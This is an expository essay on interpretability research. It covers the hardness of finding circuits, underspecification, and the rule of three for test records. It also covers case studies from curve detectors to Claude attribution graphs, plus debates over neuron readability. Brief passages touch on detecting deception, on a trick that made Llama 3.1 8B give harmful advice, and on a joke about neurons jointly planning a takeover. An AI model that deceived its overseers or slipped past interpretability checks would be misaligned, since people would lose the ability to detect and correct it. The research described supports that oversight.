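Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method for NP-complete problems that stays fast in every case as the problems grow, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem falls into a class that is probably harder still. Restricting the network to a few layers doesn't remove the difficulty, and neither does accepting an approximate answer under any of the five definitions of "approximate" they considered. They found similar obstacles to identifying the smallest set of neurons whose removal changes the output.

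But some useful searches are fast. One finds the neurons that are strongly active on every image in one set and only weakly active on every image in another. Another finds what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which is a working circuit together with one neuron in it whose removal would stop it from working.

Binary search can find a quasi-minimal circuit with little work. If a million neurons are lined up and switched off from the left, the network gives its usual output when none are off, and we can assume it doesn't when all are off. The first trial switches off half. If the output stays the same, there must be a breaking point further along, and if it changes, there must be one earlier. Each trial halves the stretch left to search, so about 20 trials will find a point where switching off one more neuron changes the output. The neurons still on just before that point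 are the circuit, but hundreds of thousands of them may contribute nothing.

Adolfi and colleagues use this to explain the mixed record of automated circuit discovery. One well-known method removes components one at a time, as long as the behaviour hardly changes. It runs quickly, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems, but it is well suited to the quasi-minimal one. It should therefore find circuits that work on the researchers' examples but include unnecessary components and may fail on other inputs. Any circuit checked on only one dataset carries this risk, as does a model checked only on a benchmark.

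These theorems are about the worst case, so they imply that a fast method will probably fail on some networks, but not that it will fail on the ones people train. Computer scientists proved in the 1980s that even training a three-neuron network to fit its examples is NP-complete, yet engineers now train networks with hundreds of billions of weights. Existing programs also solve many practical cases of the best-known NP-complete problem, deciding whether a logical formula can be true. Researchers can translate the search for a circuit on a known input into such a formula and run those programs on it.

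Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks may have structure that makes circuits easy to find, but think the evidence so far is against it. They recommend asking easier questions that still have useful answers. Their theorems are a good reason to distrust anyone who promises to find the smallest circuit for any behaviour in any network, but people can learn a great deal without finding the smallest circuit.

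### Several explanations for one network

Even an unlimited search for the circuit behind a behaviour may find more than one equally good answer. Suppose that a network contains both exclusive-or networks, A and B, adds half of each output, and answers 1 if the total is above 0.25. On the four standard inputs, it still gives the right answers if we switch off either one. A and B are therefore each a sufficient circuit, although they work in different ways.

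People can also disagree about what the parts of a single circuit mean. In A, the first hidden neuron has the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs. One explanation is that it counts the ones. Another is that it adds 1 if at least one input is 1, and another 1 if both are. The second hidden neuron is 1 only if both inputs are 1, and the output subtracts twice its value. So A computes "the count, minus two if both are 1" under the first explanation, and "at least one, but not both" under the second. Both explanations imply the same activations on those inputs, and the same effects of switching off either neuron.

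Williams and colleagues argue that researchers needn't assume each network has one true decomposition. When researchers use sparse autoencoders, for example, their choices affect whether they find a few broad features or many specific ones. Some people treat this as a failure to find the real features, but Williams and colleagues think the best division may depend on whether someone wants to control the outputs, understand how the model generalises or detect deception. This doesn't make explanations arbitrary, because Williams and colleagues would still judge them by how well they support prediction and intervention.

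This is a good answer if the competing explanations make the same predictions everywhere that matters. It is weaker if they agree only on the inputs already tried. A component might respond to fraud, or just to the word "invoice", and a few examples might fit both explanations. Researchers therefore have to test an explanation on new cases, just as they would test a model. Here they can try an honest message that contains the word and a fraudulent one that doesn't.

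### What a clean test record proves

Testing has limits that are easier to calculate, and the arithmetic is the same as for a drug trial in which no patient suffers a side effect. Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests drawn at random from the uses people will make of it. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of a perfect record is (1 − p)^10,000. To find the highest failure rate compatible with that record at 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5%:

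(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / 10,000 ≈ 3 / 10,000 = 0.03%.

If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 0.03%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit after n tests without a failure is about 3/n. At a rate of 0.03%, ten million uses would produce about 3,000 failures. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show that. Lowering the limit to one failure in ten million uses would take about 30 million tests without a failure. A single failure among the original 10,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.047%, or 4,700 failures in ten million uses.

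The calculation is valid only if the tests resemble the uses. Suppose 1% of the uses are of a kind that never appears in the tests. Out of ten million uses, 100,000 will be of this kind, and the model could fail in every one of them without contradicting its perfect test record. Testers will usually find more failures by looking for them deliberately than by drawing cases at random. But they can't then use the rule of three to estimate the failure rate, because their cases are no longer a random sample of the uses.

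### Equal scores, different networks

Two models with the same test score can behave very differently when conditions change. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. Which of these models it produces is arbitrary.

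They illustrate the idea with a simple model of an epidemic. Each infected person infects β others a day at first, and stays infectious for an average of D days. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D, and only that rate can be estimated from early data. The rate is 0.2 if β is 0.4 and D is 5 days (0.4 − 0.2), and also if β is 0.25 and D is 20 days (0.25 − 0.05). The two versions fit the early data equally well, but their peaks are very different. By the standard formula, 1 − (1 + ln(βD))/(βD), about 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first version and 48% in the second.

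In this example, both forecasts come from the same equations, and anyone can read the values of β and D. Inspection shows that the versions differ, but deciding which is right requires other evidence, such as how long patients stay infectious.

D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same problem in deep networks. They trained 50 copies of an image-recognition network called ResNet-50, changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies scored almost identically on ImageNet, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the original images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

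Larger models trained on much more data did better on average, but they still had the problem. Thirty copies of one such model had an average accuracy of 86.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On images with reduced contrast, the standard deviation was 1.9 points. The copies varied much less on some other tests, so changing the conditions doesn't always reveal a large difference between them.

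The same team trained ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. For the four types of camera in the training data, two of the copies were almost equally well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities were about equally close to how often patients had the disease. For a fifth type of camera, the two copies behaved very differently, and a hospital choosing between them could not have predicted this from their test scores. There were only 287 photographs from the fifth type of camera, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but the variation between copies was larger than chance would easily explain.

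D'Amour and colleagues found that language models with similar test scores differed in their use of stereotypes. They made 100 versions of a system that judges how similar two sentences are, and every version's scores had a correlation of between 0.87 and 0.90 with people's judgements. They then measured how strongly each version's associations between occupations and gender correlated with US employment statistics, and the results ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

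These results differ from the familiar failure in which a shortcut improves the test score. For example, a network may detect skin cancer partly from the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious patches of skin. A network that ignored the ink would score worse on that data. If training is underspecified, a better network may exist with the same score, but developers can't use the held-out test to find it.

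A defender of testing can point out that D'Amour and colleagues found all these differences by testing. They recommend designing tests for each behaviour that matters in use, which developers can do without looking inside the model. But this only works if somebody thinks of the new camera in advance. Inspection can fail too. In another of their examples, 1,000 models predicted pressure in the eye from genetic data. The models were linear, and so among the easiest to read. They did almost equally well for British people, but their accuracy varied much more for other populations. Many genetic variants occur together, so the weights showed which variants a model used but not which ones affected the eye.

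### Getting answers from the weights

If understanding a network is useful, the benefit should be measurable. One way to measure it is to compare how much work it takes to establish a fact about the network with an explanation of the network and without one.

A network that decides whether more than half the pixels in a 400-pixel black-and-white image are white has 2^400 possible inputs, too many to test. If we find that the network adds up the white pixels, each with a weight of exactly 1, and compares the total with 200.5, then we know its answer depends only on the number of white pixels, which has 401 possible values. Checking those 401 cases proves that the network is right on every image. This proof is compact because it takes much less work than checking every input, and it is possible only because we know how the network works.

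Training rarely produces such tidy weights. If each weight is within 0.001 of 1, the total for an image with about 200 white pixels is wrong by at most 0.2, and the proof still works. If each is within 0.01, the total could be wrong by 2, so we can no longer prove that the network is right on images with between 199 and 202 white pixels. In practice the errors would mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of around 0.1, and the network would almost always be right. But a proof has to allow for the unlikely case in which all the errors have the same sign. In a deep network, these allowances can build up from layer to layer until the guarantee is too loose to be useful.

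Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, who work on the theory of AI safety, give up certainty and try to estimate the answer. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, showed that this can be cheaper than running the network on a sample of inputs. (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron.)

We can calculate the average output of the exclusive-or network B, for example, from its weights without running it. Its output is ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose both inputs are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their difference then follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation √2. The average of ReLU over that curve is √2/√(2π), or 0.564, so B's average output is twice that, 1.128. An estimate from running B on 10,000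 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.009.

In a deeper network, the activations stop following a bell curve after the first layer. Wu and colleagues therefore pass along a fuller description of them:

1. Start with the mean and spread of the inputs.
2. At each layer, calculate how the weights change the means, the spreads and the relationships between neurons.
3. Approximate the effect of ReLU, using further numbers that record how far the activations depart from a bell curve.
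4. Repeat until the output, and read off its mean.

They proved that the method can beat sampling on average if the network has random weights and is wide enough for its depth. To reach an error of ε in a network with n neurons per layer, sampling takes work proportional to n²/ε², while their best method takes work proportional to n/ε² if ε is small enough. The proof covers a simpler class of activation functions than ReLU, but the main experiments used ReLU. In networks with 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers, their best methods were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four hidden layers, they were 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

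Wu and colleagues estimated how often a network's output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. For events with a probability of about one in 570,000, their typical error was under 30%. A tester who simply ran the network 5,695 times would have only about a 1% chance of seeing such an event. If none occurred, the rule of three would only let the tester conclude that the rate was probably below one in 1,900. Wu and colleagues hope that developers will eventually train networks to avoid disasters that never occur in the training data.

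This method is still far from being able to check real models. The networks had random weights, so they hadn't learned anything. The approximations worked because the networks lacked structure, but training creates structure, which makes real networks useful and hard to analyse. When Wu and colleagues used their method to train a small network to imitate another, it worked slightly less well than ordinary training. The method also needs a formula for the inputs, and nobody has one for the questions people ask a chatbot.

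Wu and colleagues have shown that a calculation from the weights can sometimes provide more information than watching the outputs for the same effort, though it doesn't give anyone an explanation to read. They conjecture that, whatever method someone uses to estimate a quantity, a calculation from the weights can do at least as well, provided that researchers also know how training produced the weights. If so, people could estimate how often one chess program would beat another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without making them play. They call the conjecture bold and consider trained networks a key open challenge.

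### Known parts and unknown algorithms

All these arguments assume that people don't yet fully understand trained networks. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) dispute this in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*. They point out that people designed and built the networks, and know their purpose and the function they are supposed to approximate. They consider it inappropriate at best to call such systems mysterious, and say that companies use the supposed mystery to sell AI. They add that experts understand pendulums and databases even though these can also behave in ways nobody predicts.

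Simon and colleagues start from many of the same facts. They agree that nothing about the process is hidden, because researchers can record every weight, activation and training example. But they think understanding is still primitive, because the parts interact in complicated ways and nobody has found a simple description of the training data. They expect science to deal with this complexity, as it has in other fields. They hope to find laws of learning that would relate to mechanistic interpretability as physics does to biology.

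Simon and colleagues don't expect a theory to describe everything, so their approach avoids the compression argument. Worst-case theorems are also less of a problem for it, because it aims to predict average behaviour accurately. For the same reason, it may be of little help with the rare failure of a particular model.

kripken, replying to Guest and colleagues, uses a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr. We can describe a chess program by its goal, by the algorithm it uses to choose moves, or by the code and hardware that run it. A player who knows that the program looks only three moves ahead can set a trap that takes four. Knowing that it plays chess, and that it runs on a particular processor, is no help. With neural networks, people know the goal and the arithmetic, but often not the algorithm.

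In a passage kripken quotes, Guest and colleagues ask why a thousand units should be harder to understand than one. Exclusive-or shows that a group of units can do things a single unit can't. Suppose one neuron multiplies its inputs by w1 and w2, adds b, and outputs 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. For it to output 1 on (1, 0) and (0, 1), w1 + b and w2 + b must both be positive, so their sum, w1 + w2 + 2b, must be positive. For it to output 0 on (0, 0) and (1, 1), neither b nor w1 + w2 + b can be positive, so their sum, which is also w1 + w2 + 2b, can't be positive. No single neuron of this kind can therefore compute exclusive-or, but a network with two hidden neurons can. Someone can know exactly what each neuron does and still have to work out what algorithm the neurons carry out together.

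Guest and colleagues accept that people don't understand the data a network has stored in compressed form. kripken replies that there are many ways to compress data and each is an algorithm, so by accepting this they reopen the question they wanted to dismiss. Guest and colleagues are right that "black box" is misleading, since every number in a network can be inspected, and that not knowing a network's algorithm is no evidence that it has a mind. But the engineers who trained the 50 copies of ResNet-50 knew each one's design, purpose and training data, and still had to test them to learn which would perform best on pixelated images.

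## Case studies of networks that have been taken apart

Since 2020, researchers have recovered algorithms from trained networks, which is the most direct answer to someone who thinks nobody can. They did this first for parts of image-recognition networks, then for small networks trained on arithmetic, and then for single behaviours of commercial language models. The explanations cover less of the network as networks get larger.

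### Curves

Researchers had seen in the early 2010s that the first layers of image-recognition networks respond to edges. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues went much further. They claimed that the features in these networks are meaningful, that people can read the circuits connecting them, and that the same features and circuits recur in different networks. Their best example was a family of neurons in InceptionV1, a Google network from 2014. Each neuron responds to curves at a particular angle.

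People tend to see the patterns they expect, so the team looked for several kinds of evidence that these neurons detected curves. The photographs that made the neurons respond most strongly contained curves, and so did images that a program had generated to excite them. The neurons also responded to artificial curves. When the researchers rotated a curve, one neuron's response faded while that of a neuron tuned to the next angle grew. The weights were consistent with curve detection, because earlier neurons that detected matching pieces of a curve excited the curve neuron, and those that detected conflicting pieces inhibited it. Members of the team later set weights by hand from their description, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the trained ones.

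That met Olah's own standard for understanding a piece of a network, but the piece was small. Curves are also an easy case, since anyone can draw one and check whether a neuron responds to it. *Zoom In* reported a harder case from the same network, a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

### Addition on a clock

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues published *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, which explained how a whole network does its task. The network, a very small transformer, took in two numbers from 0 to 112 and gave the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. People do the same calculation with 12 in place of 113 when they work out that seven hours after nine o'clock is four o'clock. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the possible pairs, and it eventually got the others right too, so it had not just memorised the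 answers it was trained on.

On a 12-hour clock, the network's method would work like this:

1. Turn each number into an angle. An hour is 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 7 becomes 210°.
2. Add the angles. The total is 480°, which is a full turn of 360° plus 120°.
3. Read off the number at that angle. The number at 120° is 4.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and adds two angles with formulas from school trigonometry:

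cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b

For 9, the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1. For 7, they are −0.87 and −0.5. The formulas give −0.5 and 0.87, which are the cosine and sine of 120°. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the gap between that answer's angle and the total. The right answer has a gap of zero, so it scores 1.

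With one clock, the right answer scores only slightly higher than the numbers next to it. The numbers 3 and 5 score 0.87, and on a clock with 113 numbers, the closest wrong answers would score 0.998. The network widens the margin by adding the scores from several clocks that run at different speeds. Suppose a second clock moves 150° for each hour. On this clock, 9 is at 270° and 7 is at 330°. They add up to 600°, which is the same position as 240°, and 4 is again at that position.

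| Possible answer | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Nanda's network used five speeds, and the researchers tested this by ablation, which means removing parts of the computation. The network got worse when they removed any one of the five speeds. When they removed everything that ran at other speeds, it did no worse, and if anything slightly better. The clock method predicts both results, because it implies that the five speeds matter and the rest is unnecessary. An explanation that merely sounded right would have been unlikely to pass both tests.

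The explanation also let researchers detect progress that the held-out test did not show. Early in training, the network memorised its training examples, but it kept failing on new pairs for thousands of further passes through the data. Then its test score rose suddenly, an effect that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how much of the network's computation used the five speeds in copies saved during training, and found that the clock method had been developing gradually long before the score rose. They could build this measure only because they already knew how the finished network worked.

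Later that year, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that similar networks can solve the same task differently. Some of their networks averaged the positions of the two numbers on the clock face instead of adding the angles. On a clock, 9 and 7 add up to 4, and their midpoint lies towards 8, at 240°. The numbers 1 and 3 also add up to 4, and their midpoint lies towards 2, at 60°. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 4 are on the same straight line through the centre. A network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on, and the lines divide the clock face like the cuts in a pizza. Unlike the clock method, this method has trouble with numbers opposite each other, such as 9 and 3. Their midpoint is the exact centre, which is on every line, so the network has to rely on clocks at other speeds for these pairs.

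Small changes to a network's design or its starting weights could determine which method it learned. Some networks used several methods at once, and others used more complicated ones. This is a problem for Olah's hope that what researchers learn about one network will carry over to others, since it didn't carry over here even between networks with the same training data and nearly the same design. Zhong and colleagues did work out the second method too, so the finding doesn't undermine the idea that people can understand networks.

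Sceptics can fairly call this a toy example. Mathematicians have understood this kind of addition for centuries, so the researchers could recognise the method once they saw sines and cosines in the weights. Nobody has a formula for answering exam questions or writing poems that they could recognise in the same way. The case still refutes the claim that training always produces a network nobody can understand, because the network learned to use trigonometry without being programmed to.

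### From arithmetic to language

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Tom Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether circuit analysis still works on a large language model, Chinchilla. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite this study against the field. Lieberum and colleagues examined only the last step of answering multiple-choice questions. They studied how the model produces the letter next to the right answer, assuming it has already identified that answer.

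They traced much of this step to a small group of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one place in the text to another. These heads picked out the letter of the correct option, and the researchers thought the heads did this by tracking each option's place in the list, such as "third item". For ordinary questions with options A to D, the researchers could simplify the heads drastically without hurting the model's performance, so most of what the heads could represent was irrelevant to the task.

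Then they replaced A to D with random letters, which would have made no difference if the heads had used only an option's place in the list. The explanation now accounted for only part of what the heads did, so they must also have used something about the usual letters. The researchers were testing their own explanation, and they reported the result as a partial failure. After months of work, they could only partly explain how the model produces a letter, and they could not explain how it determines which answer is correct.

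Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic got further with a different method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model the company was then selling. The researchers trained a substitute for part of the model, with 30 million features in place of its neurons. Most of the features were inactive on any given text, and people could name what many of them meant by reading the passages that activated them. For a single prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others and the final output. They then discarded the weak connections and grouped features with related meanings. The resulting diagram of the steps between prompt and answer is called an attribution graph.

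One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model correctly completed it with "Austin". The answer alone doesn't show whether the model worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, or memorised the ending from a similar sentence in training. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". There was also a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so both explanations were partly true.

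The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers had to check it against the real one. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that lead it to name a capital, it gave a word that was not a capital. They then replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". That result is hard to explain if the model had only memorised the sentence about Dallas.

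Some of these checks prove less than they seem to, because the way the researchers intervened guaranteed that certain effects on features in the earlier layers would agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and give most weight to changes in the model's answers, which could have come out differently. They also named and grouped the features before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust the names and groups to fit the results.

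The study of Claude 3.5 Haiku presents examples where the method worked, and the researchers say so. They estimate that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and "satisfying" was their own judgement rather than a measured standard. One of their most striking findings was that when the model wrote rhyming couplets, features for a possible last word, such as "rabbit", sometimes became active before the line had begun, and changing those features changed the line. But they found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model does not always plan ahead, or the method sometimes fails to detect it.

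Even where the method succeeds, it leaves much of the model unexplained. The substitute does not reproduce the model exactly, so each graph includes error terms that nobody can interpret. The method also doesn't explain the behaviour of the attention heads, so a graph may show that information moved from one word to another but not why. Lindsey and colleagues write that their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They warn that using these tools to search for dangerous reasoning would be quite likely to miss it.

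### Handing the work to machines

Once a graph was ready, a trained researcher usually needed one or two hours to understand it, and longer to run the checks. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, a researcher spends four to eight hours for each success. At that rate, one researcher working full time would need two to four years to explain 1,000 prompts.

Much of that time goes into naming and grouping features, which language models can now do. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave a model the descriptions of the features and asked it to group them. The model produced a group for the middle step for 97 of 100 prompts about capitals, similar to the one about Dallas. They then had the model annotate 1,000 graphs for passages from Wikipedia, and a second model picked out the graphs that a person might want to look at.

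The 97 out of 100 is a good result on a task where the researchers already knew what to look for. It is weaker evidence about behaviour that nobody has explained yet, where no one can check the machine's answer. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) partly addressed this by scoring each explanation: one model wrote it, and another tried to predict the features' behaviour from it. They also used their system on an unexplained failure, a trick that made the model Llama 3.1 8B give harmful advice. The system found groups of features responsible for the failure, which the researchers could use to change the model's behaviour.

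### Whether neurons mix unrelated concepts

Anthropic trained a substitute for Claude's neurons because the neurons seemed unreadable. After the neuron for cats and cars, researchers had found neurons in language models that were even harder to interpret, including one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In 2023 Cammarata started a project at OpenAI in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations of the 307,000 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, only 5,203 of the explanations (1.7%) accounted for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity.

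Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how extracting features with a second model proved disappointing in 2024 and 2025. Teams that had mapped the same model reported different features, and a feature labelled "God" could respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text unrelated to God. Some researchers went back to studying neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits made of ordinary neurons can be as sparse as those made of features from sparse autoencoders, so researchers may sometimes not need the second model.

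In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, himself included, had misread its most famous evidence. He re-examined the neuron for cats and cars and decided that it detects V shapes. A cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle are both pointed. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames and that rounded shapes inhibit it, which fits the new description.

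Cammarata thinks that most neurons that seem to mix unrelated things have grown by small, reasonable steps. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the combination arbitrary. In a preliminary study of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. (He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately.)

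These figures depend heavily on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. A clever person can find something in common between almost any set of things. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay, imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, warships and insulin, and suggests the common factor is that they are made in Italy. That might be a real discovery or just a clever guess. Testing it means predicting how the neuron will respond to Italian and foreign examples of something new, such as shoes.

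The figures of 1.7% and 90% for the share of readable neurons are not directly comparable, because both the model and the standard had changed, as thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a better comparison. It reports that Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons had one main meaning. The margin of error for a sample of that size is only about four percentage points. The standard was still different, though, because in 2023 an explanation had to account for most of a neuron's activity, including the weak responses, which is a stricter test than having one main meaning.

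Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 had been easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, adding improvements that other engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn, and found that 99% to 100% of those neurons were now interpretable. If other researchers confirm this, part of the old difficulty came from the design of one network, and developers may be able to make networks easier to understand without giving up performance.

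His colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, then tested whether descriptions of neurons could predict anything. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), AI agents experimented on the neurons of a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and described each one. Another model could use a description to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is fairly easy, because even a vague description such as "something about religion" would rule out most random text. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They concede that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

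In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output, as well as at what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two seemingly unrelated kinds of question, some about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and others about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

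Shone and Dunlap's 1% is a share of occasions, whereas Cammarata's 90% is a share of neurons, so neither figure confirms the other. Both are still evidence against the idea that networks usually pack concepts together at random. They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Most of the neurons involved represented something related to the fact, so a researcher can read how the model stores it, but only by reading many neurons.

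### Readable parts and a whole model

Nanda, who now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and that several of its examples still look like mixtures. He also worries about completeness. Hindustan Times illustrates this with a deliberately silly example, in which a neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks might together form part of a plan to take over the world. A list of what each neuron does would not reveal such a combination, just as nobody could tell what network A computes from either of its hidden neurons alone.

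Cammarata answers that networks should get easier to understand as more is understood about them, as in a crossword, where each solved clue helps with its neighbours. He also expects larger models to have more specialised neurons, which are easier to recognise. He says the idea that this might be most of what the field needs is highly speculative.

Larger models also use more neurons at a time. Tigges and colleagues had found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied made the model's predictions only 2.9% worse. A pseudonymous group repeated the test on 23 models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), published in November. Allowing the same 2.9% loss, they counted how many neurons each model needed for each token (a word or part of a word). In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5%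 in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one second per neuron, a person would need 79 hours to look at all 286,000 for a single token. An explanation of one behaviour can leave most of them out, as the graph for Dallas does, but anyone who wants to be sure that nothing else is going on can't ignore them so easily.

The addition network refutes the claim that nobody can understand what a trained network has learned. That claim covers every network, so one counterexample is enough, even a small one chosen because it worked. Someone who limits the claim to large networks, and says people can't understand anything in them, still has to explain why replacing Texas with California produced "Sacramento".

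Whether it is practical to understand large networks depends on the failures as well as the successes. The best figure for the failures is still Anthropic's estimate from March 2025 that its method gave no satisfying insight on three prompts in four. Since then, machines have come to do much of the work of proposing explanations, but checking them still takes a lot of resources. Someone who wants to show that a model contains no dangerous mechanism also can't study only the prompts where the method works.

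## Controlled experiments comparing inside and outside views

People can find an explanation of a network convincing even when it is wrong, so some researchers have run experiments in which they knew in advance how a good explanation should behave. For instance, it should change when the network changes. Others have used the same task to compare methods that look inside a network with methods that don't.

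### Pictures that survived random weights

For years, people judged saliency maps largely by eye. A method seemed to work if, for example, its map highlighted the bird in a photograph. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) checked whether the maps depended on what the network had learned.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests of maps meant to explain an image-recognition network's decisions. The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and working backwards until nothing it had learned was left. The second shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network on them. This network memorised more than 95% of the false labels but did no better than guessing on new images. A map that explains a network's decisions should look very different after either change.

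Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. GradCAM passed, as did the plain gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The results were mixed for methods that in effect multiply the gradient by the pixel's brightness. After the weights were randomised, a person could still make out the bird in the map, but the map no longer matched the original in which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it.

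A strip of five pixels shows how this can happen. Suppose the pixels have brightness 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, and a simple network multiplies them by the weights 0.5, −0.2, 0.9, 0.4, −0.7 and adds the results. The products form the map 0, 0, 0.9, 0.4, 0. With the random weights 0.3, 0.8, −0.6, 0.7, 0.1, the map is 0, 0, −0.6, 0.7, 0. Both maps are nonzero only at the two bright pixels, because a dark pixel gives zero whatever its weight, so someone who looks only at which pixels stand out will see the shape of the object in both.

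Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the edge detector's output. People expect an explanation to outline an object, so they were likely to approve of these maps for reasons unrelated to the network.

The experiment shows that the methods that failed are unsuitable for any task that depends on what a network has learned, such as finding its mistakes. It isn't evidence against the methods that passed, but passing is a low standard because it only shows that a map depends on the weights. Adebayo and colleagues offered the tests as a step towards better evaluation, not as a verdict on existing methods.

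### A neuron with three meanings

A common way to interpret a neuron is to collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried this on BERT, a language model from Google. When they used questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 in the last layer were all questions about the meaning of songs. With sentences from Wikipedia, the top examples described events and began with a date. With sentences from novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had used only one of these collections would probably have accepted a wrong interpretation of the neuron.

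To see how common this was, the researchers showed pairs of annotators lists of ten sentences without saying how the sentences had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons, 82% of the lists for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, and 14% of the lists of randomly chosen sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text.

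BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so their activations form clusters. The most extreme sentences in a collection along any direction are likely to come from the same cluster and resemble one another. A different collection has different clusters, so its most extreme sentences differ too. The annotators were also inclined to see patterns, some of them much more than others.

Even so, Bolukbasi and colleagues found some meanings that were consistent across datasets. For 1.9% of the neuron-word pairs they checked, the word became steadily more common or steadily less common in all four datasets as the neuron's activity rose. That share is small, but far larger than chance would produce. They advised testing an interpretation on several datasets.

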